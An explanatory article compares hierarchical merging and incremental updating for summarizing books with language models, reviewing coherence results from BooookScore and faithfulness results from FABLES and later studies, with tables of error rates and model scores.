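# Faithfulness and coherence loss when language models summarize books by merging smaller summaries

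## How does a language model summarize a book it cannot read in one call?

Automatic book summarization means using a computer to reduce a whole book to a page or two of prose. People now do this with large language models, which have learned from vast amounts of text to answer or continue the text a user gives them. In a single use of the model, known as a call, the user supplies a prompt containing instructions and usually some material to work on, and the model writes a reply.

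Every language model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it can take into account in one call. The instructions, the material and the reply must all fit within that limit. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) allows up to 1.3 or 1.4 tokens per word and puts *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has about half a million words, at close to 600,000 tokens.

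For years, ordinary novels were far too long for a language model's context window. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a book summarizer built at OpenAI from GPT-3, which had a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Two years later, GPT-4 took about 8,000 tokens, and *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 100 recent books that averaged 190,000 tokens. Even the 128,000 tokens of GPT-4 Turbo were not enough for most novels. *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) could use one-pass summarization, which gives the model the whole book in a single call, on only 47 of its 126 novels.

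Many current models can take in a whole book at once. For example, the model described on OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, accepts up to 922,000 tokens of input. Summarizing in chunks is still used for inputs longer than a model's context window, and *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses both standard procedures for doing this.

A book too long for a model's context window is cut into chunks, contiguous pieces short enough for one call each, and the model builds a summary of the whole book from summaries of the chunks. In one of the two standard procedures, the call that produces the final summary includes none of the book's text. This arrangement also interests people who work on AI safety because it resembles an amplification tree, in which many bounded reasoners answer a large question by passing short reports upward.

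### The two procedures and their prompts

Chang and colleagues split each book into non-overlapping chunks that end at sentence boundaries. A book of *L* tokens in chunks of *C* tokens gives *L*/*C* chunks, rounded up. In most of their runs, *C* was 2,048. They then compared two ways of combining the pieces, both already available in LangChain, a popular open-source library for building on language models.

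Hierarchical merging runs as follows.

1. The model summarizes each chunk in a separate call. The prompt contains that chunk and no other part of the book.
2. The model merges neighboring summaries into one. Each merge step takes as many consecutive summaries as the window can hold, after leaving room for the instructions and the reply.
3. From the second merge at a level onward, the model also receives an earlier merged summary from the same level, as context for what came before.
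4. The merged summaries go through the same process again, level by level, until one is left.

Merging smaller summaries takes three prompts, one to summarize a passage, one to merge summaries, and one to merge summaries using earlier ones as context. The prompts differ mainly in the material they contain. In all three, Chang and colleagues tell the model to include vital information about events, settings, characters and motives, to introduce people and places briefly when they first appear, and to put flashbacks and changes of viewpoint into chronological order. The summary must stay within a word limit and read as though it was written in one go. If it is too long, the program asks again, up to a fixed number of times.

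With the first of these prompts, a model summarizing chunk 60 by itself cannot know which characters the reader has already met, or that a character who appears there died in chunk 12. Chang and colleagues expected such problems, especially in books with several narrators or a nonlinear timeline, so they tried the second procedure.

Incremental updating reads the book in order and keeps a single running summary.

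1. The model summarizes the first chunk. This is the first version of the running summary.
2. The model receives the second chunk together with the running summary, and rewrites the summary to take in whatever is new and vital.
3. The same happens with every later chunk. Whenever the summary grows past its maximum length (900 tokens in most of the runs), a separate call compresses it before the reading goes on.
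4. The version that stands after the last chunk is the summary of the book.

The three prompts here are summarize, update and compress. Chang and colleagues found that the model kept adding material at each update and rarely removed any, even when given a target length. The compression prompt therefore gives the summary's current word count and its limit, and instructs the model to drop details that add little to the story.

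An update is harder than a merge because the model has to decide what matters in the new chunk, what to cut from the old summary, and whether to reorder the whole summary. But during an update the model reads the book's own text alongside a summary of the story so far, and no call in basic hierarchical merging includes both.

Both procedures leave phrases like "in this section" and material from the acknowledgments or the author's biography in the final summary, so Chang and colleagues added a last prompt to remove them.

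### The tree in OpenAI's 2021 system

Hierarchical merging predates the prompts above. Wu and colleagues introduced it with GPT-3, which they trained further on summaries written by hired labelers and on the labelers' choices between pairs of machine-written summaries. Chang and colleagues used the same structure without the additional training.

It helps to draw the calls as a tree with the final summary at the top. A leaf is a call that reads the book's own text. Every other call is a merge step and reads only summaries. The height of a call is the number of merge levels between it and the leaves below it, so a leaf has height 0 and a call that merges leaf summaries has height 1. The tree depth is the height of the top call. A typical book in the OpenAI system looked like this:

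| Height | What each call reads | Longest summary allowed | Calls per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (leaf) | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | about 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens | about 20 |
| 2 | up to 8 summaries from height 1 | 384 tokens | about 3 |
| 3 (top) | the summaries from height 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

The three calls at height 2 are calculated from the other rows; the remaining figures come from Wu and colleagues. A long book occasionally needed a fourth level. Wu and colleagues aimed to shrink the text by a factor of 5 to 10 at each step, though usually by less at the top, where only two or three summaries may be left to merge. Two hundred leaves of 600 tokens make 120,000 tokens of story, and the final summary may use 384 tokens, less than 1/300 of that length.

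Chunks of 600 tokens leave room in the 2,048-token window for summaries of earlier passages. The input to each leaf call contained its own passage and as many of the model's earlier summaries at the same level as would fit. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the input for summarizing pages 5 and 6 also includes the tail end of the summaries of pages 1 to 4. A 600-token passage and a 128-token reply leave about 1,300 tokens free, enough for ten earlier leaf summaries of full length. Calls at higher levels have much less room. Thirteen full-length leaf summaries take 1,664 tokens and the merged summary may need another 192, which leaves room for one earlier summary.

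So "hierarchical merging" covers two different ways of writing leaf summaries. In OpenAI's system, the model has some context from earlier in the story, while the prompts of Chang and colleagues give it none. A finding about the leaves of one system may not apply to the other.

A smaller choice is where to split the book. Wu and colleagues placed chunk boundaries partly at random, with a preference for chapter breaks and other white space, and found that moving them changed the summaries a good deal. The same model can therefore produce different summaries of the same book even when the prompts stay the same.

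### How often does the model rewrite a fact?

The two procedures differ most in how a fact gets from the page to the final summary. A book of 190,000 tokens, the average in Chang and colleagues' collection, splits into 93 chunks of up to 2,048 tokens.

Suppose each merge combines up to ten summaries, close to the number in OpenAI's first merges. The 93 leaf summaries become ten summaries at height 1, the last made from only three, and those ten are merged into the summary of the book. The tree has a depth of 2, and the whole job takes 104 calls. A fact that reaches the final summary has been written three times, once at each level of the tree, whether it comes from the opening scene or the last page.

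Under incremental updating, the number of times the model rewrites a chunk's facts depends on the chunk's position in the book. The model writes the first chunk's facts in the initial summary, and those facts then pass through 92 updates. Facts from the last chunk pass through one update, and facts from chunk 47, in the middle, pass through 47. The average over the book is also 47 writings per chunk, before counting compression calls, compared with three in the tree.

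The gap widens with length. For a book of 1,000 chunks, merging summaries ten at a time would take three levels, so every fact would be written four times, while updating one summary chunk by chunk would put the book's opening through 999 updates. The same difference appears when merging search results. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) reduces *N* retrieved passages to *M* by merging them, and notes that doing one merge at a time can rewrite a single passage as many as *N* − *M* times, whereas merging many pairs at once, layer by layer, limits the number of rewrites to the logarithm of *N*/*M*, rounded up.

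These are counts of rewrites, not errors. In an update, the model may copy most of the old summary word for word, so 92 updates may amount to only a few real revisions. It can't do that in a merge when it must fit ten summaries into the space of one or two. A fact can change or drop out each time it passes through the model, and we can only find out how often that happens by measuring it.

Three rewrites is also a minimum. In their prompt for merging with context, Chang and colleagues tell the model to combine the earlier summary and the new ones into a single text. Yuan and colleagues also describe each merge at a level as building on the context from the previous merges. When a program works this way, facts from the early chapters pass from one merge to the next within a level as well as up to the next level, so the model may rewrite them more than three times.

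### Coherence, faithfulness and omission

A summary can go wrong in largely unrelated ways. In a hypothetical novel, Ines, a lighthouse keeper's daughter, burns the harbor ledger because it contains enough evidence to convict her brother Tomas of smuggling. Years later she confesses to Corvin, the harbor clerk, and goes to prison.

A coherence error is a place where the summary confuses its reader, judged from the summary alone. For example, "At last Ines tells Corvin everything" is a coherence error if no other sentence explains who Corvin is, even though the sentence is true of the novel.

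Faithfulness is whether a summary's claims are true of the book. "Tomas burns the harbor ledger to hide his own smuggling" is unfaithful because Ines burned it, but the sentence is clear, grammatical and easy to believe. Someone who had not read the novel would have no reason to question it, and a whole summary made of such sentences could be coherent but false throughout. Merging can make a summary more coherent but less faithful. If one leaf summary has Ines burning the ledger and another has Tomas burning it, a model told to produce one smooth account may name only Tomas, which removes the contradiction that might have alerted a reader.

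An omission is something important in the book that the summary leaves out or leaves unexplained. The sentence "Ines burns the harbor ledger to save her brother from a smuggling charge" is true and clear, but a summary that stops there omits the confession and prison sentence that end the book.

A reader who meets the name Corvin without an explanation can tell that something is missing, and Chang and colleagues class such gaps as coherence errors. But no reader can tell from the summary alone that the ending has been left out. Finding that kind of omission requires someone who knows the book and can judge what in it was important.

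Wu and colleagues had their labelers use much the same criteria, which they called coverage, accuracy and coherence. The labelers judged each summary against the text the model was given in that call, which for a merge step means other summaries. If a leaf summary contains the false claim that Tomas burned the ledger, a merged summary that repeats the claim is still accurate by this standard.

They worked that way because a labeler needed more than 12 hours on average to read a full book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as one task from the tree took. Coherence is far cheaper to check because annotators don't have to read the book. Those hired by Chang and colleagues needed about half an hour per summary, at 15 dollars each. Chang and colleagues left any systematic test of faithfulness to later work because, they said, books were too long for the checking methods available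 in 2023.

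## Which method gives the more coherent summary?

Hierarchical merging gave the more coherent summaries with the models of 2023, as long as the chunks were short. Most of the evidence comes from Chang and colleagues, who had GPT-4 summarize 100 books by both methods and hired four people to mark whatever confused them. The annotators marked 840 errors in the incremental summaries and 353 in the merged ones. The size of that gap depends on how one counts, and it disappeared when one model read the books in much longer chunks. When the annotators compared the summaries side by side, they split almost evenly over which was better.

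### How the annotators worked

Famous novels make a poor test because a model may have seen summaries of them in training. BookSum, an older collection, pairs public-domain books with summaries from study-guide websites, and GPT-4 could complete several of those summaries from their opening words. Chang and colleagues therefore bought 100 recent books, including Prince Harry's *Spare* and Brandon Sanderson's *Tress of the Emerald Sea*, and searched online and found no summaries of any of them. Most are novels, some with several narrators or a nonlinear timeline, and a few are memoirs or histories.

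GPT-4 read the books in chunks of 4,096 tokens and could write summaries of up to 1,200 tokens. The annotators were experienced English proofreaders from the freelancing site Upwork. Each read the summaries of 25 books without seeing the books, highlighted every confusing span and wrote a question about it. For example, one highlighted a sentence in which "a mysterious man" introduces the hero to a new belief, and asked who the man was.

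Only one person annotated each summary, so nobody could check how often two readers would mark the same places. Instead, Chang and colleagues had the same four annotators return weeks later to review marks on 25 books they had not annotated themselves, and judge whether each highlighted span really was confusing. They upheld 79.7% of the human marks, including cases where the reviewer agreed that the span was confusing but thought the question missed the point.

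### Eight types of error

Chang and colleagues then sorted the marks by hand into eight types. The table gives the number of errors per 100 sentences of summary, with the total in the last row.

| Type of error | What confuses the reader | Incremental | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, object or place appears without enough explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
| Event omission | The summary mentions an event but leaves out key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
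| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing or thin | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The story jumps in time or changes viewpoint without warning | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail contributes nothing to the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Two parts of the summary contradict each other | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Language | The grammar or wording is faulty or ambiguous | 0.82 | 0.71 |
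| All eight | | 21.86 | 12.70 |

The three omission types, which are all gaps a reader can notice without the book, make up 65% of the errors in the incremental summaries and 57% in the merged ones. They account for more than three quarters of the difference in errors between the two. The annotators saw only finished summaries, so the errors they marked can't be traced to a particular call, but compression is a plausible cause. A call with instructions to drop minor details could delete the sentence that introduces Corvin, the harbor clerk, and keep the one in which Ines confesses to him.

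### Is the ratio 2.4 or 1.7?

The ratio of the raw counts, 840 to 353, is 2.4, while the ratio of the rates in the table, 21.86 to 12.70, is only 1.7. Both can be right if the incremental summaries contained more sentences. Dividing each count by its rate gives about 3,840 sentences in the 100 incremental summaries and 2,780 in the merged ones, or 38 and 28 per summary.

Longer texts have more room for errors, so *Lost in Stories* (2026), a study of contradictions in stories written by language models, reports errors per ten thousand words.

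The cost of scoring the summaries offers a rough check on the sentence counts. Chang and colleagues also had GPT-4 look for errors, with one call per sentence, so the cost rises with the number of sentences. They estimate $797.50 for the incremental summaries and $566 for the merged ones, a ratio of 1.41. This is close to the 1.38 ratio of sentence counts that the error rates imply.

However, counting errors per sentence has its own problem. In a second set of GPT-4 runs, with chunks of 2,048 tokens, the incremental summaries again cost 36% more to score but were only 3% longer in tokens (805 on average, versus 779). Incremental updating seems to have produced more and shorter sentences. If the annotated summaries had the same pattern, the incremental ones contained well over 1.7 times as many errors as the merged ones in the same amount of text. The ratio per word is probably between 1.7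 and 2.4, and merging is more coherent by any of these measures.

Merging does slightly worse in only one row of the table, with 1.03 inconsistencies per 100 sentences in the merged summaries and 0.97 in the incremental ones. This difference is too small to show whether merging produces more contradictions. The merged summaries contain 2,780 sentences, so their rate amounts to about 29 marked inconsistencies across 100 books, and two or three fewer would have reversed the order. Merging could still cause contradictions, because it combines summaries that the model wrote separately and that may disagree.

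### An automatic version of the annotators' task

To test more models, Chang and colleagues gave the task to GPT-4. Their metric has the same name as the paper, BooookScore, and is the share of a summary's sentences in which GPT-4 finds none of the eight errors. For a summary *S* made up of the sentences *s*₁ to *s*ₙ:

BooookScore(*S*) = (1/*n*) × Σ [GPT-4(*E*, *S*, *s*ᵢ) = "No confusion"]

Here *E* is a prompt that defines the error types, and the sum runs over all *n* sentences. Each bracket is 1 if GPT-4 outputs "No confusion" and 0 if it identifies an error. A 40-sentence summary with errors in six sentences would score 34/40, or 85 on the 100-point scale used in the results. The score for each combination of model and procedure is the average over all its summaries.

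GPT-4 judges one sentence at a time, with the full summary as context. When Chang and colleagues had it judge a whole summary at once, it raised too many trivial questions. The prompt also includes two complete summaries with 42 annotations as examples. In early trials without definitions and examples, far more of GPT-4's marks were wrong. A sentence counts as one error however many questions it raises, since questions such as "Who is John?" and "Is he Lia's husband?" concern the same gap.

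To validate the metric, Chang and colleagues mixed GPT-4's marks with the human ones in the review described above, without telling the reviewers which were which. The reviewers upheld 78.2% of GPT-4's marks, almost the same share as for the human marks. The total scores also agree well. Incremental updating scores 82.1 based on the human marks and 82.4 based on GPT-4's, while merging scores 89.4 and 90.8.

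GPT-4 was less accurate at classifying errors. It labeled too many errors as omissions and found fewer cases of duplication and faulty language than the annotators did. The overall score is therefore more reliable than any breakdown by error type.

A one-point difference between two models' scores could easily be noise. Chang and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples from the scores of GPT-4's incremental summaries, and the sample averages had a standard deviation of 0.015, or 1.5 points on the 100-point scale.

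### What happens with other models and longer chunks?

The next table gives each model's scores and average summary length in tokens. The GPT-4 figures differ a little from those above because these runs used shorter chunks and a limit of 900 tokens per summary.

| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Score, merging | Score, incremental | Length, merging | Length, incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
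| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 | 779 | 805 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 | 667 | 485 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 | 523 | 657 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 | 552 | 494 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 | 679 | 559 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 2,048 | 72.4 | none | 685 | none |

With chunks of 2,048 tokens, merging produced more coherent summaries than incremental updating for every model that could do both. LLaMA 2 could not do incremental updating. It copied text from the chunks until it reached the length limit, and then did not follow the instruction to compress. Even its merged summaries were highly repetitive.

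Chang and colleagues suggest that incremental updating does worse because its instructions are harder to follow. The gaps between the two methods fit this explanation fairly well. Merging leads by about 17 points for two weaker models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral, and by less than 7 for GPT-4. Claude 2 fits less well because it produced the best merged summaries of all but still had a gap of 12.5 points.

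Length does not explain the lower coherence of incrementally updated summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral wrote shorter summaries by incremental updating than by merging, yet the shorter summaries scored far lower. Chang and colleagues also found no visible relation between length and score among GPT-4's incremental summaries.

When Claude 2 uses chunks of 88,000 tokens, its incremental score rises from 78.6 to 90.9, while its merging score hardly changes, going from 91.1 to 90.3. Incremental updating now leads by 0.6 points, but that is well within the noise, so the two methods are level.

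With chunks that long, Claude 2 needed only two updates for a book of average length, instead of 92. This suggests that incremental updating loses coherence because it takes so many updates, and that summaries lose almost no coherence when a model needs only a few.

It is less clear how far the number of updates must fall before coherence improves. GPT-4's incremental summaries scored 82.5 with chunks of 2,048 tokens and 82.4 with chunks of 4,096, although doubling the chunk size halves the number of updates for an average book from 92 to 46. The second set of summaries also had a higher length limit, so this isn't a clean comparison, but there is no sign that halving the updates helped. The table has no runs between 46 updates and two, so there may be a large improvement somewhere in that range, or the improvement may be particular to Claude 2.

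A small side experiment agrees with the Claude 2 result. Chang and colleagues used science fiction stories of 4,000 to 6,000 words, short enough for GPT-4 to summarize in one call with little or no text cut off. They had GPT-4 summarize the stories both this way and by incremental updating, then scored the summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with summaries written by people. One-pass summaries scored 14.9, compared with 13.7 for incremental summaries using 512-token chunks and 13.2 for those using 256-token chunks. For one story that they read closely, they judged the incremental summary more disjointed than the one-pass summary, with redundant detail about the setting and the weapons.

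These are small differences on a crude measure. Still, the stories were short, so book length can't explain why the incremental summaries were worse.

Longer chunks also had a drawback that BooookScore doesn't detect. Janika Oza's novel *A History of Burning* follows several generations of an Indian family in Uganda. When Claude 2 summarized it in chunks of 88,000 tokens, the summary left out the first generation's entire story and focused on the end of the book.

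Summaries of the same novel show how little a coherence check can reveal about faithfulness. Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of a character called Hari, a mistake that readers couldn't detect without the book. GPT-4 described his parentage correctly in one place and incorrectly in another, so a careful reader could notice from the summary alone that something was wrong. On its *book summarization* page, the UMass Amherst NLP group calls BooookScore's restriction to coherence a major limitation. The group's follow-up study, FABLES, was meant to address this by asking people who had read the books.

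### How many errors did the annotators miss?

One annotator per summary can find many errors, but probably not most of them. The best evidence for this comes from an older study, *SNaC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), which collected about 9,600 marked spans in summaries of books and movies, including book summaries by OpenAI's 2021 system. Three crowdworkers read each summary.

Four of the seven types of error concerned coherence: characters who appear without introduction, references to unexplained events or objects, abrupt changes of scene, and contradictions. The other three were repetition, bad grammar and unclear pronouns. Unintroduced characters were the most common error, just as entity omissions were in GPT-4's summaries.

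Chang and colleagues built a list from GPT-4's errors without starting from this one, and found mostly the same types of error. Their list also includes missing motives and irrelevant details, and gives less space to language errors because GPT-4 rarely made them.

Goyal and colleagues report about 30 coherence errors per summary, while the GPT-4 summaries had 8.4 with incremental updating and 3.5 with merging. GPT-4 wrote much better than the models of 2021, but some of the difference comes from the number of readers, because Goyal and colleagues combined the errors marked by three readers.

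A single crowdworker found 71% of the unintroduced characters that two others had marked between them, 36% of the abrupt scene changes and only 17% of the unexplained events and objects. If the proofreaders missed errors at similar rates, their counts of 840 and 353 are both well below the number that several readers would have found together.

Missed errors matter less for comparing the two procedures if the annotators missed about the same share in both, but Chang and colleagues did not test whether they did. For both the human annotators and GPT-4, they measured what share of the marks were justified (precision) but not what share of the errors were marked (recall).

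BooookScore also gives every error the same weight. A sentence with a pointless detail lowers the score as much as one that makes the plot impossible to follow. For this reason, Goyal and colleagues had declined to offer a single score. They argued that overall error counts can't be compared, because how serious an error is depends on the reader and on how the summary is used. Tanya Goyal is an author of both papers, so the later one is something of a change of mind. Chang and colleagues defend equal weighting by saying that nobody has a good way to assign the weights.

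A last worry is the evaluation's reliance on GPT-4. The error types come only from GPT-4's summaries, so a model that makes a new kind of error could score well because that error is not on the list. GPT-4 also acts as the judge and may favor its own writing, though any such bias wasn't strong enough to put it ahead of Claude 2, which had the highest score.

### Which summaries did readers prefer?

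Chang and colleagues also asked the four annotators to choose between the two GPT-4 summaries of each book. The annotators didn't know which procedure had produced which summary, and the order varied. Each of the 100 pairs had one judge.

| Question | Preferred incremental | Preferred merging | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 44 | 54 | 2 |
| Level of detail | 83 | 11 | 6 |
| Structure and pacing | 35 | 59 | 6 |
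| Logic and clarity | 38 | 53 | 9 |

Readers overwhelmingly preferred incremental summaries for detail, but their overall preference for merging was weak. If they had no preference, a split at least as uneven as 54 to 44 would still occur more than a third of the time. Chance alone would produce a lead at least as large as the one on logic about one time in seven. The lead on structure is harder to dismiss as luck, because chance would produce one at least that large less than one time in fifty.

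Readers noticed that merged summaries were better structured, but many still chose the incremental summary because it was more informative. Chang and colleagues conclude that the right method depends on what the user needs.

Annotators in this study preferred incremental summaries for their level of detail, but leaned toward merging on the other three questions. Later researchers have sometimes overstated this result. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025), which uses incremental summaries in one of its methods for judging novels, cites the study as evidence that they fit human preferences better.

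Overall ratings of long summaries are unreliable. When Goyal and colleagues had three crowdworkers rate the coherence of 100 book summaries on a five-point scale, agreement was only 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A similar study of short news summaries reached 0.48. The book ratings also correlated more strongly with language errors than with coherence errors, and had almost no relation to abrupt changes of scene. People are much more consistent when they mark the passages that confuse them than when they rate a whole summary.

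### Does the order hold for newer models?

There seem to be no published BooookScore results for models from 2025 and 2026. The code that Chang and colleagues released includes a sample command for Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, with chunks of 150,000 tokens, but no scores for it. The code also includes a second version of the metric, which sends sentences to the judge in batches. Its scores for a current model may not be comparable with those in the 2023 table.

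Later work mostly reuses the procedures but measures something else. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) tests both procedures for faithfulness. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) calls the merging procedure "BooookScore", which may mislead a reader looking for the metric of that name. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* compares one-pass summaries with summaries the model writes from memory, and has a language model judge them.

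*NexusSum* (2025) describes a newer hierarchical system for summarizing stories and reports that it improves coherence. Part of the evidence is higher ROUGE scores, but Goyal and colleagues found that ROUGE does not penalize coherence errors.

*BookAsSumQA*, from November 2025, comes closest to repeating the comparison. It runs both procedures on 30 public-domain books with two models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. It tests how much useful information a summary contains rather than looking for confusing sentences.

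A language model reads the book in small pieces and builds a graph of the characters and their relationships. It uses the important links in the graph to write questions with answers, such as how two people in *Vanity Fair* feel about each other. A model then tries to answer the questions from the summary alone, and the score depends on how closely its answers match the ones from the graph.

Most of the summaries in this test focus on one of 14 genres or "aspects", such as romance or crime, and are limited to 300 tokens. *BookAsSumQA* also includes general summaries. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, which count the words shared between the two answers.

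| Summaries | Model | Merging | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused on one genre | GPT-4o mini | 22.49 | 21.90 |
| Focused on one genre | Llama 3.1 8B | 22.43 | 21.91 |
| General | GPT-4o mini | 20.65 | 20.63 |
| General | Llama 3.1 8B | 19.86 | 20.72 |

For the focused summaries, merged summaries still score higher than incremental ones, as they did in 2023, but only by about half a point on this measure and by no more than one point on the two other measures of matching answers. For the general summaries, which are closer to what the annotators read in 2023, the ranking depends on the model. Llama's incremental summaries score higher than its merged ones on all three measures.

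In this test, both methods did worse on longer books, but incremental updating's disadvantage did not grow with book length, as it should have if every update lost information. For GPT-4o mini's focused summaries, merging led by 0.85 points on books of under 20,000 words, 0.27 on books of around 100,000, and 0.62 on books of more than 200,000.

The test has weaknesses too. The books come from BookSum, so the model answering the questions may draw on memorized parts of the novel as well as the summary. Nobody has yet compared the scores with human judgments. The test also measures coverage, so a summary full of unexplained names could score well if it contained the right facts.

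Even so, the result is a little surprising because readers in the preference study found the incremental summaries more detailed by 83 to 11. The length limit is one likely reason, since GPT-4's summaries in 2023 ran to about 800 tokens, which left room for detail that a 300-token summary has to drop. *BookAsSumQA* suggests another reason, which is that a model handling the old summary and a new chunk together may be worse at picking out the material on one theme.

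## How much of a merged summary is true of the book?

Roughly three quarters of the claims in merged summaries by early 2024 models were true of the book. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) had people check, one claim at a time, summaries of books they had already read. When the models worked from chunks of 2,048 tokens, the readers judged 73% of the claims to be true of the book. Claude 3 Opus scored 91%, but this is weak evidence about merging because its chunks were so long that it could usually read a whole book in one call.

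### Finding people who had already read the book

To avoid paying people to read whole novels, Kim and colleagues recruited 14 native English speakers on Upwork, asked which recent books they had already read, and bought 26 of the titles. The books average 121,000 tokens, and the longest, Rebecca Yarros's *Fourth Wing*, has 244,000. Most came out in 2023 or early 2024, which makes it less likely that a model had seen them in training, though one dates from 2020 and another from 2022. All but one are fiction, and nearly half of those are romances.

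In February 2024, five models summarized every book using the merging code and prompts that Chang and colleagues had released, producing 130 summaries of about 600 tokens each. Kim and colleagues then used GPT-4 to break each summary into atomic claims, which are single statements that a reader can check separately. They prompted it to use names instead of pronouns and to include enough context for each claim to make sense alone. They checked 100 of the claims and traced every one to its summary. In a sample of 20 summaries, 3.8% of the sentences had no matching claim, and most of those were empty phrases about danger and intrigue.

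The annotators saw the claims beside the searchable full text of the book. They labeled a claim "faithful" if it was accurate, "unfaithful" if it misrepresented the story, "partial support" if the book supported only part of it, and "can't verify" if they couldn't tell. They also explained their choices and quoted the book where they could. One person judged all five summaries of a book, in random order, and earned $200 for about 11 hours of work. The 3,158 labels cost $5,200 in total.

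Kim and colleagues found a second person who had read two of the books. The two readers gave the same label to 91% of 115 claims. Most claims are faithful, so even careless readers would often agree by chance. Corrected for this, the two readers' agreement was 0.62 out of 1, which is respectable for this kind of work.

### The share of true claims

The table gives the percentage of claims with each label.

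| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partial support | Unfaithful | Can't verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7 | 17.2 | 11.5 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5 | 13.1 | 11.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2 | 16.0 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 0.4 |

All five models nominally used the same procedure, but the amount of merging differed greatly. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, an average book has about 60 leaf summaries. Kim and colleagues describe merging neighboring summaries in pairs, which would take six levels. The code they used can merge more than two at a time, so there may have been fewer levels. With chunks of 100,000 tokens, five of the books fit into one chunk, twenty need two, and *Fourth Wing* needs three. With Claude's chunks, *Fourth Wing* is the only book too long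 for a single call.

The 73% figure combines results from the three models that used short chunks. Of the 2,001 claims in their summaries, 1,457 were faithful. These models rank in the same order for faithfulness as they did for coherence in the study by Chang and colleagues, with GPT-4 first and Mixtral last.

Claude's score of 90.9% excludes two books, *Same Time Next Year* and *The Guest*, for which Claude had to merge a summary of the story with a summary of leftover material. For *The Guest*, the leftover material was a table of contents or something similar, and Claude replied that the two summaries didn't seem to belong to the same story. The annotators labeled the claims in these failed attempts anyway. Counting them lowers Claude's score to 88.9% and nearly doubles its number of unfaithful claims, from 12 to 23. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring how accurate Claude's summaries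 are, but Claude successfully summarized only 24 of the 26 books. Both excluded books are also far shorter than 180,000 tokens, so it is puzzling that they had a second chunk.

Kim and colleagues report that five of 130 summaries contained only faithful claims, though elsewhere they give the number as four. In the worst summary, two thirds of the claims were wrong or partly wrong.

The errors were also spread unevenly. Two of GPT-3.5 Turbo's 26 summaries were entirely faithful. If each claim had the same 71.5% chance of being faithful, independently of the others, a summary with 23 claims would be entirely faithful less than one time in a thousand. Some books may be much easier to summarize than others, or some annotators may have been more lenient. Most books had only one annotator, so it's impossible to tell these explanations apart.

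A score of 100% is not a realistic target either, because even two people who know the book disagree about some claims. None of the 130 summaries was written by a person, so nobody knows what a careful human summary would score with the same readers.

### Right names, wrong story

Kim and colleagues labeled 205 of the unfaithful claims by hand according to the type of mistake, setting aside 42 that were unclear. A claim could have more than one label, so the percentages below are shares of the labels.

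| What the claim is about | Share | Example | Why the annotator rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state of a character or relationship | 38.6% | Roman's father is pressing him to join the family business | His father bribes people to get Roman his dream job |
| An event | 31.5% | Athena's mother learns that June sold her daughter's manuscript and confronts her | She never confronts June |
| A cause or effect | 11.2% | An abusive ex-boyfriend becomes a suspect because the murders are so meticulous | He becomes a suspect because of the abuse |
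| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The narrative is non-linear, with flashbacks and alternate worlds | The narrative is largely linear |
| Thoughts and feelings | 7.5% | Meeting Athena fills Juniper with admiration and self-doubt | Nothing in the book shows that Juniper admires Athena |

In most of these examples, the characters appear in the book and the situation is close to one in it, but the model gives the wrong motive or adds a scene that seems likely given the plot. For example, a mother who discovers that someone has sold her dead daughter's manuscript might well confront the thief.

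Kim and colleagues also recorded what was needed to refute each claim. For 36.8% of the labels, one passage was enough. For example, one summary places a gathering at Victor's house, but in the book it happens at Helen's. Another 50.2% needed indirect reasoning, either putting together several parts of the book or pointing out that nothing in it supports the claim. In one summary, Alex and Jack bond over their shared experiences. The annotator objected that they have none, because Jack comes from a rich family and the little the book reveals about Alex's background rules out a similarly sheltered life.

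Another 7.2% depended on the annotator's judgment, such as whether a character makes any real effort to confront his past. The last 5.7% required knowledge from outside the book. One summary calls Hannah Grace's *Wildfire* the first in its series, and the annotator knew it was the second. The book does not give its place in the series, so by a strict definition this isn't a faithfulness error.

### What else did the readers complain about?

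After labeling the claims in a summary, the annotators wrote a general comment on it. They were instructed to address omissions, the order of events, and whether the summary emphasized the right things. Kim and colleagues then coded the comments. The next table shows the percentage of each model's summaries with each problem.

| Problem | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Mixtral |
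|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something important is missing | 52.0 | 80.8 | 65.4 | 84.6 | 65.4 |
| Events are out of order | 33.3 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| Too much weight on minor matters | 20.8 | 34.6 | 19.2 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| Vague or generic statements | 0.0 | 23.1 | 3.9 | 38.5 | 38.5 |
| Influence of front or back matter | 0.0 | 23.1 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 34.6 |

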